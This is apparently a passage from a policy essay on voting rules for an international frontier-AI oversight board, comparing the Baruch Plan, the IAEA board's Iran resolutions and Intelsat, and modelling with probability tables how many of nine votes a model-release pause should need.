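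None of these votes created an authority. Gromyko sent the US text of December 1946 to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). Under that text, the system would begin only when the countries essential to its success had ratified the treaty, so the Soviet Union would have had to agree to give up its veto. In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and the talks stopped two months later.

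A plan that kept the veto would probably have failed too. Wu calls the veto a major obstacle, but the two sides also disagreed about who should move first. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic bombs before setting up controls, while the United States would not give up its bombs until the controls worked. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm. Wu thinks the Soviet Union probably also saw an advantage in delay because its own bomb program was progressing. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

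The episode is good evidence for critics of consensus that a technology can advance faster than talks, but better evidence for defenders of consensus that outvoting the other country able to build the technology achieves nothing. A board for frontier AI could remove vetoes over penalties, but only through a founding treaty accepted by every country that would lose a veto.

### How the nuclear agency votes

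The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a more modest job than the authority Baruch proposed. It inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Its board has 35 governments, each with one vote. Under its *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the budget and the choice of director general need a two-thirds majority, and nearly everything else needs a simple majority of those voting yes or no.

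The voting rules do not mention consensus, but the board prefers it. In 2005 the Arms Control Association described a vote as a last resort for resolutions of this kind. The board had taken a vote only twice in the previous two decades, both times over North Korea, according to Rediff's *India votes to refer Iran to UNSC* (2005).

In August 2005 the board agreed by consensus to call on Iran to halt sensitive nuclear work that it had just resumed. Iran rejected the demand, as The Irish Times' *IAEA unanimously votes for Iran resolution* reported. The board voted the following month, and again several times since:

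| Date | What the board did | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | In favour |
| June 2026 | Demanded information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | Against |
| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

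The tallies for 2005 and 2006 come from Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) and *IAEA* (2006). Those for 2026 come from Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026) and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA board also found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

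A consensus rule would have blocked all four resolutions in the table. All four would have passed under a rule requiring two thirds of the yes and no votes, because at least 87% of those votes were in favour each time. If the rule had instead required two thirds of all 35 board members, or 24 votes, abstentions would have had the same effect as no votes, and only the 2006 resolution would have passed.

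The two reports of Iran to the Security Council passed by similar majorities but had very different results. In 2006 Russia and China supported the report, and the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities, then imposed sanctions when it refused. In 2026 both countries opposed the report and could veto any action on it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, called the move "an exercise in futility". By 18 November Iran had still not accounted for its uranium or let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

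Governments had once found a way round those vetoes. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but they could be made to return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto now favoured sanctions, much as reversed consensus favours the adoption of trade rulings. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned. Iran, Russia and China say the step had no legal effect, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. Reversing the default officially restored the sanctions but did not win over the countries whose cooperation they needed.

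Voting has let the IAEA make a formal finding against a country with powerful allies, which it could not have done by consensus. Voting can also be fast, because any member can ask for a meeting, normally with at least 72 hours' notice, and any governor can ask for a vote to end the debate. A board for frontier AI could easily copy these rules.

Countries that lose a vote can use the lack of consensus to dispute the result. After the 2005 vote at the International Atomic Energy Agency, Iran's envoy said that the agency had no mandate to act, according to RFE/RL. Iran's foreign minister complained in 2026 that Israel and the United States had attacked within 24 hours of the agency's June 2025 resolution, and asked whether the agency was providing political cover. The timing does not show that the vote caused the attack. But Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors after the strikes,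 and an agency that depends on access could lose it if countries see its findings as a step towards punishment. An AI company might likewise stop sharing test results with a board that could use them to shut down its model.

### What a leader will accept

Intelsat, the satellite organisation, is the most encouraging precedent for getting a leading power to accept some limits. According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control to get the public relations benefits of an international one. Its partners could delay important decisions for 60 days, until later agreements replaced this right with a two-thirds rule.

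A leading AI power might similarly accept a 60-day hold on a release while refusing a veto. The hold would give other members time to test a model and publish their findings. It would also be expensive for a company whose model may be out of date within months, so the offer would be worth more to that power's partners than Intelsat's was.

However, a hold prevents harm only if the findings persuade the leader, who can go ahead on day 61. Intelsat also had only one leader. A rule that gave both the United States and China that position would let each veto the other, and the board would again need consensus on everything that divides them.

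### Nine members and one model

Arithmetic can help determine how many votes a pause should need. Suppose a board has nine members who each review every new model. Each member has an 80% chance of recognizing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of mistaking a safe model for a dangerous one. Their mistakes are independent, and each votes to pause whenever they think a model is dangerous.

If all nine must agree to pause, the board catches a dangerous model only when every member notices, and 0.8 multiplied by itself nine times is about 13%. If any one member can pause, a safe model gets through only when nobody raises a false alarm, which happens 39% of the time. The other 61% of safe models stop. The rules in between do much better:

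| Votes needed to pause | Equivalent number of votes needed to release | Dangerous models caught | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Over 99.9% | 61% |
| 2 | 8 | Over 99.9% | 23% |
| 3 | 7 | Over 99.9% | 5% |
| 4 | 6 | 99.7% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 98% | 0.09% |
| 7 | 3 | 74% | Almost none |
| 9 | 1 | 13% | Almost none |

If the default is reversed, so that no company may release a model until all nine members agree that it is safe, the results are the same as when any one member can pause a release. The chance that a dangerous model gets through falls from 87% to about 1 in 2 million, and the share of safe models that are blocked rises from almost none to 61%. Both boards decide by consensus, with the same members and evidence, and differ only in the default.

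The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is and how common dangerous models are. If 1 model in 100 is dangerous, requiring five votes to pause is best when missing a dangerous model is between about 1 and 45 times as bad as stopping a safe one. Four votes are best from 45 to 1,600 times, and three from 1,600 to 58,000. Letting a single member pause makes sense only above about 2 million times. Somebody who thinks a bad release could end civilisation may accept that figure, but for any smaller disaster the board should require at least two votes.

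Consensus could catch far more than 13% of dangerous models if the members talk first. If they share what they have seen and then all support whatever the majority found, a unanimous vote to pause would be as good as the five-vote rule, catching 98% of dangerous models. Gerardi and Yariv's work on juries gives some reason to expect members to share evidence honestly, but only if they all want the same thing and nobody vetoes the final decision.

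### Shared mistakes and opposing interests

The figures depend heavily on members making mistakes independently. Members who all read the developer's own test report will probably miss the same dangers. If they rely entirely on one report that is as accurate as a single member, the board catches 80% of dangerous models and stops 10% of safe ones under every voting rule in the table.

Members can also vote according to their interests. Three company representatives might never vote for a pause, while two other members might always vote for one, perhaps because they want to slow a rival or because they oppose all frontier AI. The next table shows the effect of each problem by itself. The first figure in each cell is the share of dangerous models caught, and the second is the share of safe models stopped.

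| Votes needed to pause | All nine rely on one report half the time | Three members never vote to pause | Two members always vote to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 36% | Over 99.9%, 47% | 100%, 100% |
| 3 | 90%, 8% | 98%, 2% | Over 99.9%, 52% |
| 5 | 89%, 5% | 66%, almost none | 99.5%, 3% |
| 9 | 47%, 5% | None, none | 21%, almost none |

If the board relies on one shared report half the time, it cannot catch more than about 90% of dangerous models under any voting rule, and the only remedy is to pay for separate tests. Opposing interests do the most damage when a pause requires either every vote or only one. Three members who never vote for a pause make a unanimous pause impossible, and one member who always votes for a pause can stop every release if a single vote is enough.

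If the board has both kinds of conflict of interest, only four members vote on the evidence. Requiring three votes to pause then catches nearly every dangerous model but stops 34% of safe ones. Requiring four catches 97% and stops 5%, and requiring five catches 82% and stops 0.4%. A board could do better by barring members from voting on their own models or those of direct rivals. This rule would be hard to apply, because a government whose national champion is under review has much the same interest as the company.

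### Different rules for different decisions

No single rule suits everything a frontier AI board would have to decide. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats AI development as a series of separate collective decisions, beginning with whether to build a system, and argues that the weight given to different groups may need to change from one stage to the next. It does not design an institution, but its reasoning supports a board that uses consensus for some questions and votes on others.

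Consensus suits safety standards, such as how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because developers have to run the tests, there is usually time to argue, and objections from people who build the systems may expose flaws. But companies could use consensus to keep tests weak or block them entirely, which would weaken any pause that depends on them. The board should keep old tests in force until it agrees on new ones, and allow a vote if a subject still has no test after a fixed time.

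A pause should need only a few votes. On a nine-member board, three is a reasonable number if most members are independent. Requiring those votes to come from at least two groups would stop three companies from pausing a competitor by themselves.

Resuming should need more votes than pausing. If a simple majority could lift a pause, three members could hold a model only until the other six called a vote. Requiring seven votes to resume would let any three members extend the pause after a second review with new tests. If that review is as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 5% of safe models are delayed and about 1 in 350 remain paused afterwards. About 6 in 10,000 dangerous models get through.

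Some of the IAEA board's decisions are already harder to reverse than to make. The board can adopt most resolutions by simple majority, but it needs a two-thirds majority to reconsider one within four months.

Three members could abuse such a rule to stop a model forever. One solution is to require more votes the longer a pause lasts, for example three for the first 60 days and five, a majority of the board, after that. This is safer for developers but riskier for everybody else, because a board with three members who never vote for a pause would sustain only about two thirds of the long pauses it should.

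Governments will probably resist a low voting threshold for pauses. Forethought found that international organisations usually reserve their strictest voting rules for money, security and changes to the founding treaty. The countries that build frontier AI would see a pause as a security question. They are more likely to accept a short delay, as the United States did in Intelsat, so a time-limited pause has the best chance of attracting them.

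Members would also argue about which voting rule applies. A company might say that a proposed pause counts as a new safety standard and therefore needs consensus. If choosing the rule also requires consensus, the company can block the pause. The founding documents should let someone independent, or a simple majority, decide which rule applies.

A low threshold for pauses still has no effect on a developer outside the board. The Indian Express suggests a layered system, in which national laws bind the companies, international agreements set the capability levels that trigger testing, and inspectors check only the most capable systems. Consensus could work for the international layer if national regulators already had the power to pause a model at home. Governments would then use it to coordinate pauses, and if they failed to agree, national regulators could still pause models themselves.

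### What evidence would settle it

Much of the disagreement is about testable facts. The most useful experiment would measure how often reviewers notice dangers and how often they make the same mistakes. Researchers could plant known dangers in some models, leave others alone, and have several teams judge them separately. If the teams mostly miss the same dangers, the voting threshold matters little and the board should spend its money on different kinds of tests. If their mistakes are mostly independent, a threshold of three or four votes out of nine would be much better than unanimity.

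In a drill, a board could receive a realistic warning about an invented model while observers timed how long it took to decide under consensus and under a vote. If consensus produced a pause within days when the evidence was strong, the argument that consensus is too slow would be much weaker. Members would probably agree more easily in a drill than in a real case because they would have nothing at stake, so a slow result would be more informative than a fast one.

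Verification needs a harder test, in which one team tries to hide a large training run and inspectors try to find it. The claim that rivals cannot trust each other would be weaker if the inspectors repeatedly succeeded, but if they kept failing, that would suggest that consensus and voting are both premature and strengthen the case for putting dangerous work under a single international body. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* recommends considering such a monopoly because it would need less invasive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty.

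Evidence on whether a company will obey a decision that costs it billions has to come from real agreements. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examines non-compliance with earlier security agreements, which is a useful start, but few of those agreements involved private companies in a race. The voluntary accord that US technology companies signed in 2026 could provide more direct evidence. The companies pledged to accept outside auditors and independent board oversight, and President Trump called the pledges "morally binding". If a company stays in the accord after an auditor's objection delays a valuable release, that would be good evidence that developers will accept being overruled. If companies leave or ignore the auditors the first time compliance is expensive, a board will need the force of law before its voting rule can matter.
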